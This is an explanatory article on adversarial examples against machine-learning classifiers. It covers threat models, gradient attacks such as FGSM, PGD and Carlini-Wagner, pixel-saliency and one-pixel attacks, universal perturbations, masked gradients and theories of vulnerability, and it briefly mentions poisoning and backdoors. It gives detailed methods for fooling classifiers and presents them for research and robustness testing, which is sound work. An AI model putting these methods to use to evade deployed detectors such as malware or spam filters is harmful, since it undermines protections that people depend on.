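# Adversarial examples: how attackers learn what a classifier relies on and change inputs to fool it

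## What is an adversarial example, and what can the attacker know and change?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong, even though a person still recognises it or it still works the same way when a computer runs it. In the usual example, an attacker changes the brightness of a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly gives it a different label. Spam filters, speech recognisers and detectors of malware (harmful software) have the same weakness, though the changes there can be noticeable, as long as the spam can still sell its product and the malware still runs. The field of adversarial machine learning studies these and other attacks on systems that learn from data, as well as defences against them.

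### A classifier with three pixels

A classifier is a function that takes an input, encoded as a list of numbers, and returns one score for each of a fixed set of classes. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Image classifiers in real use take a hundred thousand numbers or more and compute the scores with millions of learned parameters, called weights, but a toy classifier that takes three pixels has the same parts.

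Suppose a classifier decides whether a strip of three grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), shows a bright bar in the middle. The score for "bar" is the middle pixel minus the average of its neighbours, x₂ − (x₁ + x₃)/2. The score for "blank" is always 25. The strip (100, 130, 100) scores 30 for "bar", which is higher than 25, so the classifier predicts "bar".

The decision boundary is the set of inputs on which the top two scores tie. In this example, it is every strip whose middle pixel is exactly 25 levels brighter than the average of the other two. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each part of the input changes. The gradient of the "bar" score is (−½, 1, −½), so one extra level on the middle pixel adds a point and one extra level on either neighbour subtracts half a point.

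Training also needs a loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on an example whose class is known. A common method turns the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum, and takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. For the strip above, the probability of "bar" is 99.3% and the loss is 0.007. Whoever trains the model adjusts the weights to lower the loss over many examples, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The gradient of the loss on this strip is about (0.003, −0.007, 0.003), so brightening the outer pixels and darkening the middle one raises the loss. Changing each pixel by three levels gives (103, 127, 103). The "bar" score drops to 24, the probability of "bar" falls to 26.9%, and the prediction changes to "blank". The middle pixel is still 24 levels brighter than its neighbours,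 so anyone who saw a faint bar before will still see one.

### The formal definition, and how to measure a change

Write x for the original input, y for its true class, C(x) for the class the model predicts, and δ for the perturbation, the change the attacker makes. If the model was right to begin with, so that C(x) = y, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

C(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

with x + δ still a legal input (no pixel below 0 or above 255). The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed.

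Three norms are very common. L0 counts the nonzero entries of δ. L2 is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. L∞ is the size of the largest entry, ignoring sign. Each perturbation below lowers the toy's "bar" score from 30 to 24 and fools it.

| Perturbation δ | Altered strip | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −6, 0) | (100, 124, 100) | 1 | 6 | 6 |
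| (2, −4, 2) | (102, 126, 102) | 3 | 4.90 | 4 |
| (3, −3, 3) | (103, 127, 103) | 3 | 5.20 | 3 |

Each row shows a six-point change that is as small as possible in one norm but larger than necessary in another. An attacker with an L0 budget of one pixel has to change that pixel a lot, while an L∞ budget favours a small change to every pixel.

Work on images often states the budget as ε = 8/255 in L∞. Image files usually store each greyscale pixel, or each red, green and blue value of a colour pixel, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs divide by 255 so that inputs run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each stored value move up or down by at most 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker can change every value by this much at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and pushing every one to the limit makes a perturbation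 whose L2 norm is about 12.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. An L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of, say, 0.5 therefore describe very different attackers. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, is hard to interpret without knowing the attack, the norm and the budget.

The formula doesn't test whether y is still the right answer after the change. In the toy example, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 15 can reach (115, 115, 115), a strip of uniform grey. The classifier correctly labels it "blank", but under the formula this is still a successful attack. The definition only works if ε is small enough that no permitted change alters the true class, and someone has to judge that separately from the mathematics. Experiments on people are needed to measure how well a small norm matches what they notice.

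### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model states the attacker's aims and powers, and research groups have used different words for its parts. The closest to an official vocabulary is in voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its current final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They call an attack with adversarial examples evasion. Their glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. This definition is looser than the formula above and doesn't include a norm.

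*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea and two others, 2026) is a draft successor to the 2025 edition and builds on the same series, AI 100-2. The draft, NIST Special Publication 2400-102, came out on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. Its keywords include evasion. NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks by taking actions. The 2025 edition's account of evasion stands until a final version replaces it.

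The main distinction among attack goals is between an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, and a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model predicts the class t that the attacker picked, so that C(x + δ) = t. With two classes, as in the toy example, the two goals are the same. With a thousand, the targeted goal is much stricter. In the older literature, "targeted" can mean something else. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 survey of the field, uses it for an attack on particular samples, such as those of one user, and calls an attack that aims at a chosen wrong class "error-specific".

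The attacker's knowledge makes the largest practical difference. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights, and in NIST's definition the training data too. In the toy example, such an attacker can read the gradient, (−½, 1, −½), directly from the weights. Vassilev and colleagues concede that these are very strong assumptions, but justify the setting as a test against the worst case. An attacker who can only send inputs and see scores has to estimate the gradient from queries. In the toy example, brightening the left pixel by one level lowers the "bar" score from 30 to 29.5, and repeating this for the other two pixels gives the full gradient after four queries, counting the original strip. A real image has far more pixels, so this method needs many more queries. If the classifier returns only a label, (101, 130, 100) comes back as "bar", exactly like the original, and the attacker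 learns very little until some change crosses the boundary. An attacker who can't query the classifier at all has to train their own model, called a surrogate, compute the perturbation on that, and hope that it transfers to the target. All of these weaker positions count as black-box here. NIST keeps "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

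Biggio and Roli object, I think correctly in substance, to the idea that a black-box attacker knows nothing.

An attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and therefore roughly what data it learned from. The attacker must also know what kind of features it uses, or no change would have any effect. For example, if a malware detector monitors what a program does while it runs, padding the file with code that never executes does not affect the detector's decisions, however many queries the attacker can make.

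What the attacker may change depends on the object. In a digital image, the attacker can change any pixel within the budget. In a program, the attacker has to preserve the harmful function, so they might only add instructions that never run. A feature that counts instructions can then go up but not down. Biggio and Roli express such limits as a set of permitted modifications, which replaces the norm or is used alongside it. These limits make attacks harder. If the attacker in the toy example can brighten pixels but not darken them, the same six-point drop requires (106, 130, 106), an L∞ change of six instead of three.

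The threat model also has to specify who or what must still accept the altered input. For a photograph, this is normally a human viewer, which is why the changes are required to be imperceptible. A spam message has to be readable to its recipient but can contain odd words. Malware only has to keep working when a computer runs it, so an attacker can easily add a long stretch of dead code, even though this is an enormous perturbation by any norm.

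### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and ordinary error

Evasion changes the inputs to a trained model and leaves the model as it is, while poisoning interferes with training. Suppose someone adds mislabelled strips to the toy classifier's training data, and the learned threshold ends up at 35 instead of 25. The strip (100, 130, 100) is now classified as "blank", even though nobody has altered it. Backdoor attacks combine both methods. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to the inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

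In model extraction, the attacker wants the model itself, which for the toy classifier means the numbers (−½, 1, −½) and 25. The classifier doesn't have to make any mistakes for this to work. Vassilev and colleagues therefore class extraction as a breach of privacy, whereas evasion is a breach of integrity. Extraction can still prepare for evasion, because the extracted copy makes a good surrogate.

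NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover ordinary inaccuracy. Every classifier gets some unaltered inputs wrong, and clean accuracy measures the share it gets right. Random noise is closer to an attack but still different, as the toy example shows. If each pixel of (100, 130, 100) moves three levels up or down at random, with equal probability, only one of the eight possible outcomes, (103, 127, 103), changes the prediction. Noise produces that outcome one time in eight, while an attacker can choose it every time. A model can therefore do well on clean and noisy inputs and still fail under attack. For this reason, Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack. They sketch two hypothetical classifiers, and the one that is more accurate without an attack loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger.

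### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli trace the subject to a seminal 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues on spam filters. Lowd and Meek followed almost immediately, and also worked out how to probe a filter by querying it. Both groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to a message could get it past a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, without making the message much harder to read. Many papers instead date the subject from later work by Szegedy and colleagues on deep networks, the many-layered models that had recently come to dominate image recognition. Biggio and Roli call this the field's primary misconception.

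Spammers were meanwhile doing something similar by hand. They misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the message in an attached image, where a text filter could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added noise to the images, much as websites distort letters to keep out bots.

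Gradient-based attacks date from 2013. Vassilev and colleagues credit two groups with independently writing the attack as an optimisation problem and solving it with the model's gradients. Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs, including support vector machines and small neural networks, by looking for the altered input that the model would misclassify with the greatest confidence. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", attacked deep image classifiers by looking for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would produce a chosen class.

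Biggio has an interest in this argument about priority because he co-wrote one of the two 2013 papers, but the dates support him, since the field already had a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2007. The earlier work also shows that depth cannot be what makes a classifier vulnerable, because spam filters that only add up word weights were fooled by small, deliberate changes in 2004. The 2013 work on deep networks then showed that the most accurate image classifiers of the day had the same weakness, and that the changes could be too small for a person to see.

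## How does an attacker who has the model compute the perturbation?

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient exactly and use it to decide how to change each pixel. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so one calculation is enough. The gradient of a deep network changes with the input, and most of the methods below account for this.

### A linear classifier with 10,000 pixels

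Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score, and predicts "cat" if the score is above zero. Pixels run from 0 to 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.01, about 2.5 grey levels out of 255. Lowering a pixel with a positive weight by 0.01, or raising one with a negative weight by the same amount, reduces the score by 0.0001. Changing all 10,000 pixels this way reduces it by 1.0. A photograph that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, so the classifier no longer predicts "cat".

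Now suppose someone changes every pixel by 0.01 but tosses a coin to choose each sign. This perturbation is as large as the previous one in L0, L2 and L∞, and differs only in direction. But most of its effects on the score cancel, so the typical shift in the score is √10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.01. The noise would have to be 60 times stronger, changing every pixel by more than half its range, to typically shift the score by 0.6.

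*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that, in general, an attacker can shift the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of the weights. If the weights are equal in size, random noise typically shifts the score by ε·m·√n, so the attacker's shift is √n times larger. That factor is less than 2 for the three-pixel strip, 100 in this example, and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Training on random noise doesn't protect a model much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of ±0.25 on every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of images deliberately perturbed by that amount, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise.

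The best direction depends on the norm, as it did for the three-pixel strip. An L∞ attacker moves every pixel by the full ε, an L2 attacker moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, and an L0 attacker changes only the pixels with the largest weights.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but at any particular input it has a gradient, which plays the same part for very small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed treating the network as if it were linear around x and taking the best L∞ step:

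δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each entry by 1 or −1 (or by 0 if the entry is 0). This is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. To push the classifier toward a chosen class t, the attacker computes the loss as if t were the right answer and subtracts the sign instead of adding it.

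On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made a network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. This ε is large, equal to 64 grey levels, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. For a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, where the method is exact, the error rose from 1.6% to 99%. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change a network's answer in one published example.

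The weakness of FGSM is that it measures the gradient once and then trusts it for the whole distance. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the error on ImageNet stayed between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32, so a step up to sixteen times longer gained almost nothing. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) helps explain why. Many networks are piecewise linear, so a straight line drawn from an image passes through a series of regions, and the gradient changes at each border. The study found that the borders are much denser along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The gradient therefore goes out of date fastest in exactly the direction the attacker wants to go. (Whether linearity explains why adversarial examples exist at all is a separate dispute.)

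### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take short steps and measure the gradient again after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the procedure from random points and made the case for it as a general test of robustness. It is known as projected gradient descent, or PGD, and each step is

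xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₖ, y))),

where α is the step length and Π is the projection. For an L∞ budget, the projection resets any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and does the same for pixels that have gone below 0 or above 1.

A two-pixel example shows what each part is for. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, each limited to 4 levels in either direction, and suppose they raise the loss by 3a + b(a − 1.5). The gradient at the start is (3, −1.5), so FGSM jumps to (4, −4), which raises the loss by only 2. PGD, with steps of one level, moves to (1, −1) and then (2, −2). There the second entry of the gradient has become positive, so PGD starts increasing b and moves through (3, −1) to (4, 0). The next step would lead to (5, 1), which exceeds the limit on a, so the projection brings it back to (4, 1). PGD ends at (4,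 4), which raises the loss by 22.

With a different starting point, PGD can miss the best corner. From (−3, −4), it moves to the corner (−4, −4), where the loss is up by 10 and every small permitted move lowers it. The attacker can't tell from there that a better corner exists, so attackers usually run PGD from several random starting points and keep the best result.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters in real networks. They took a few images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that their search might have missed isolated peaks with higher loss. The experiment covered only a few images,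 and I put more weight on the results of other attacks they tried on the networks they had trained to resist PGD.

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With ε = 8/255, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, and 46.8% under PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten points. On MNIST, restarts also lowered accuracy. A hardened network scored 91.8% against 100 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

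Later attacks kept the loop but changed how each step is computed. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016, with later revisions), a version with momentum, in which each step also carries over part of the earlier ones, won both the targeted and untargeted attack competitions at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. This version attacked several models at once.

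An untargeted attacker can also save time by aiming for the incorrect class that takes the least change to reach. Suppose class A is 2 points behind the leader and gains 1 point per unit of change, while class B is 3 points behind and gains 3. Class B is the better target because it catches up after 1 unit of change instead of 2. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) ranks the candidate classes on this principle, by dividing each class's confidence by the length of its gradient. Combined with a self-tuning form of PGD, this method ran five times faster than the best previous attack and succeeded more often.

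### The smallest change: Carlini and Wagner's attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fixed the result, a chosen wrong class t, and looked for the smallest change that produces it. "The model must predict t" is a yes-or-no condition with no gradient to follow, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised

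‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Z stands for the scores before the model turns them into probabilities. With κ = 0, f is the number of points by which t trails the best other class, and it drops to zero when t catches up. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by that many points, so the model is more confident in its mistake. The constant c sets the penalty for failure. If c is too low, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and if it is too high, the attack crosses the boundary quickly but changes the image more than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that worked by repeatedly halving the range.

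On the three-pixel strip (100, 130, 100), "blank" scores 5 points lower than "bar". The smallest L2 change that makes the scores equal is (1.67, −3.33, 1.67), which has length 4.08. But image files store whole numbers, and rounding the change to (2, −3, 2) leaves the scores tied. Raising one outer pixel by another level gives "blank" the higher score and increases the length to 4.69. Carlini and Wagner had to make similar corrections on real images because their perturbations were so small that rounding could undo them.

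Szegedy and colleagues had already combined a distance and a loss in this way. The improvement came mostly from the choice of loss. Earlier attacks used the logarithm of a probability, and when a model is almost certain, its probabilities barely respond to small changes in the image. Carlini and Wagner measured a typical gradient of about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is then a million times too large later. The gap between raw scores changes at a much steadier rate, so one value of c can work for the whole search. In their comparison on digits, attacks using the older loss needed changes about a quarter larger on average.

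They also needed to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, so they wrote each altered pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which is in that range for any w, and searched over w instead of clipping the pixels.

Carlini and Wagner's attack reached its target class on every image tested, with random targets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. FGSM succeeded on 42%, 51% and 2%, respectively. When each attack could pick the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's made an average L2 change of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier method that repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves to the nearest boundary. The improvement in L∞ was slight. For random CIFAR-10 targets, their attack needed an average change of 0.013, compared with 0.014 for iterated FGSM. For the easiest targets, iterated FGSM needed the smaller change, 0.0078 compared with 0.0092. Their attack was also typically 10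 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ methods, though it never took more than a few minutes per image.

### Picking out the influential pixels first

The attacks so far can change every pixel. An attacker with an L0 budget must choose a few to change, so it helps to know how each pixel affects each class. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, with a row for each class and a column for each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which that class's output changes as that pixel gets brighter.

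Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used the Jacobian to build an adversarial saliency map. For each pixel, let α be the rate at which the target class's output changes as the pixel brightens, and β the sum of the rates for all the other classes. A pixel is useful if brightening it raises the target's output and lowers the total for the rest, so it scores α·|β| if α is positive and β is negative, and zero otherwise. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs by adding their values. In one of the paper's examples, a pixel with α = 5 and β = 0.1 fails because β is positive, and another with α = −0.5 and β = −6 fails because α is negative. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair passes. The attack turns the best pair fully on, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats until the network predicts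 the target or the attack reaches its limit on changes to the image.

On MNIST, this attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. The perturbation is small in the sense that it changes few pixels, but it changes each of them a great deal, so a viewer can often see specks.

The map ignores how likely each class is, because β counts every class other than the target equally. Suppose a model gives the current class a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, a third class 0.01, and all others zero. The target only has to overtake the current class, but the attack can pass over a useful pixel because it also raises classes that have no chance of winning. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) fixes this by weighting each class's rate by that class's probability. The attack in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine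 Learning* (2019) has no fixed target. At each step it chooses the best pair of pixels for any class, and it needs to change an average of only 14.9 of the 784 pixels.

Image size limits the saliency attack more severely. Carlini and Wagner estimated that scoring every pair of values in an ImageNet picture would take about 2³⁶ operations per step, and they counted the attack as a failure on ImageNet. Their own L0 attack starts by allowing changes to every pixel. It runs the L2 attack, rules out changes to the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. On MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average for a random target, while the saliency attack changed 56 on the same network. On ImageNet, the L0 attack changed 410.

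In the extreme case, the attacker changes only one pixel. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, review 32 studies of this attack and trace the idea to Su and colleagues in 2017. Attackers usually search for the pixel with differential evolution, which starts with a set of candidates (each a position and a colour), combines them to make new ones, and keeps those that fool the model best. This search needs the model's scores but no gradient.

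Changing a single pixel can fool a classifier only if some pixels influence the score much more than others. In the 10,000-pixel classifier above, turning one pixel from black to white moves the score by 0.01, so it would take 100 such pixels to match the spread-out attack's change of 1.0. Morshed and colleagues write that changing one pixel can mislead a classifier "reliably", but they also find that the effect is stronger in low-resolution images and that the field relies too heavily on toy benchmarks. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which makes full use of gradients, still changed 5.9 pixels on average on CIFAR-10 when the target was the easiest class to reach.

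### RisingAttacK: directions instead of pixels

A pattern spread over many pixels can also influence the scores. The singular vectors of a Jacobian are patterns of this kind. They are directions in the image, at right angles to each other, ranked by how strongly a step along each one changes the scores. In the three-pixel classifier, only one of these directions changes the scores, and it is proportional to (−½, 1, −½). Brightening all three pixels equally is a step at right angles to that direction, so it changes neither score.

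Gradient attacks tend towards such directions even though they don't compute singular vectors. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) compared adversarial perturbations with the strongest singular vector on 2,000 test images and found that the two aligned less closely as the perturbation grew. An attacker who uses singular vectors to make larger changes therefore has to recompute them along the way.

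Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, do this in RisingAttacK, developed at North Carolina State University. The goal is stricter than a single wrong class. The attacker names K classes in order, for example "car, tree, table", and the model has to rank exactly these at the top. At each iteration the attack

1. computes the Jacobian at the current image and treats the network as linear there;
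2. rewrites the ranking as a list of inequalities between scores, such as "car above tree";
3. finds the singular vectors of the Jacobian of those inequalities;
4. solves for the smallest mixture of these vectors that satisfies the list;
5. trims the most extreme 0.5% of the pixel changes and starts again from the new image.

The fourth step makes the problem much smaller. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, but with one target class the attack keeps seven scores and six inequalities, so it has to find only six numbers.

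Paniagua and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that four standard networks all classified correctly. Two of the networks are convolutional (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two are vision transformers (ViT-B and DEiT-B). The table gives success rates after 60 iterations, averaged over five random sets of targets. The previous best method, QuadAttacK, is listed second.

| Network | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 30 |
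|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% / 100.0% | 95.6% / 99.7% | 83.1% / 83.4% | 66.4% / 20.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% / 100% | 99.9% / 100.0% | 98.1% / 83.4% | 40.7% / 0% |
| ViT-B | 93.9% / 100.0% | 57.1% / 99.8% | 98.6% / 78.3% | 95.3% / 32.7% |
| DEiT-B | 97.9% / 100% | 99.9% / 99.8% | 99.6% / 96.1% | 51.5% / 6.4% |

RisingAttacK is clearly better at dictating long rankings. For one target the older method succeeds at least as often, and RisingAttacK's advantage is a smaller change: an average L2 of 0.61 on ResNet-50 compared with 1.44. (The published table appears to have its L1 and L2 headings swapped, since an L1 norm can't be smaller than the L2 norm of the same perturbation.)

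The claim that RisingAttacK "consistently" beats QuadAttacK is based on a combined measure that multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. On ViT-B with five targets, RisingAttacK comes out ahead by 1.76 to 1, even though it failed on more than two fifths of the attempts and QuadAttacK failed on almost none. The sizes are averaged over successes only, so an attack that fails on the hard images can appear to need smaller perturbations than it does. Paniagua and colleagues themselves warn that sizes are comparable only when success rates are similar. NC State has announced that the RisingAttacK program is public so that others can test their own networks with it.

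### One perturbation for many inputs

All of these attacks compute a new δ for every image. A universal perturbation is a single δ, within the budget, that changes the model's prediction on most images it is added to. In the 10,000-pixel linear classifier, the best δ depends only on the weights, so the same pattern works for every photograph. Unless some pixels are already black or white, it lowers each photograph's score by 1.0 and flips the prediction for those that scored between 0 and 1.

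Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single pattern can work across images, even though a deep network's gradient differs from one image to the next. Their method goes through a set of images. Whenever the current δ fails to fool the network on an image, the method adds the smallest extra change that does, then trims the total if it exceeds the budget.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, computed perturbations more directly, from the singular vectors of the Jacobians of a network's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. A pattern that strongly disturbs an early layer on a few images tends to disturb it on others. Using only 64 images, they built perturbations that changed the prediction on more than 60% of a set of 50,000 images. The perturbations also worked on other networks.

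A universal perturbation seems to work on many images because their gradients have a lot in common. An attacker can collect the gradients of many images, scale each to length 1, and look for the few directions that most of them share. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) explains theoretically why these shared directions contain successful perturbations. A universal perturbation can also be sparse. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2025) looks for singular vectors with few nonzero entries, so that changing the same small set of pixels works on many images.

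### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack shows that the model can be fooled on that image, since anyone can run the altered file through the model and see the wrong label, but a failed attack is much harder to interpret.

If we multiply both of the three-pixel classifier's scores by 100, the strip (100, 130, 100) scores 3,000 for "bar" and 2,500 for "blank". The boundary hasn't moved, so (103, 127, 103) still fools the classifier. But the probability of "blank" is now about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the loss is then also zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. FGSM would have a 0% success rate, even though the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before.

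Something very similar happened with defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it inflated the network's scores, from an average total size of 5.8 to 482, which wiped out the gradients that several of those attacks relied on. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they shrank the scores back, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images. Their own attacks, which use raw scores, succeeded on every image. FGSM, however, kept failing even after they rescaled the scores, and they said they couldn't explain why.

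Accuracy under a given attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the best attack. More steps, more restarts or a different loss can lower that limit. Raising the budget until the attack should succeed also helps show whether it is strong enough. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, although an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common digits, no classifier can get more than about 10% of those grey pictures right, so the attack must have been too weak. Later researchers called the general problem masked gradients and built standard sets of attacks, such as AutoAttack, to detect it.

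A failed attack proves that no permitted change would fool the classifier only if the attack is known to find the worst permitted change. FGSM finds it for a two-class linear classifier if the gradient is computed correctly and no pixel is near black or white, so if that step doesn't flip the prediction, no other change within the L∞ budget will. For a deep network, showing that no permitted change works requires a separate mathematical proof.

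## Why do small changes fool classifiers at all?

An attacker can use the gradient to find which way to push an image, but the gradient doesn't explain why the decision boundary is so close. A network that classifies 95% of new photographs correctly could in principle keep its boundaries well away from those photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that researchers still don't agree on why this doesn't happen. Some explanations concern how networks compute, and others concern patterns in the data or the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

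### Near-linear behaviour in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input, so the effects of thousands of changes too small to see add up, as in the 10,000-pixel classifier. FGSM's success supports this, because a single straight step would rarely work if the network's response changed direction almost immediately.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object to the linear explanation, arguing that less linear classifiers are not more robust and that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation has already failed. PGD's advantage over FGSM also supports this objection.

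A more basic gap is that linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why trained networks depend on patterns so faint that small changes can reverse them. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses a toy problem to show that a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can be very hard to fool. Each image has 3,072 values, all near −1 (black) or all near +1 (white), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each. A classifier that averages the values and checks the sign is linear, yet it withstands a change of almost 0.9 to every value. The attacker's changes add up across the pixels, but so does the difference between black and white. The 10,000-pixel classifier was easy to fool because the photograph's score was smaller than the shift the attacker could cause.

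### Patterns that predict the class but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues' answer is that such patterns are really in the data and help with classification. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, written y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

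E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose a positive value for a feature points to the correct class and a negative value points to the wrong one. A feature that averages 0.8 is robust if an attacker can lower its average only by 0.1, to 0.7. A feature that averages 0.3 is non-robust if the attacker can lower its average by 0.5, to −0.2, because it then points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered images, so it does not penalize using the non-robust feature.

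To test whether networks learn from such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network. For each training image, they chose a wrong class and used 100 steps of PGD to find a small perturbation that made the network predict that class. They labelled the perturbed image with the wrong class and trained a new network on only these images. A person would still see a cat in every picture of a cat, but its label might be "deer". Finally, they tested the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

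The experiment used CIFAR-10 (with an L2 budget of 0.5) and a version of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes (with an L2 budget of 3). In one variant, the wrong class was random, and in the other it followed a fixed rule, such as always being the next class on the list.

| New network's training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
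| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the stricter test because a network that learned only what people see in those pictures would label every clean cat a "deer" and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained something that also predicts the class of ordinary images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

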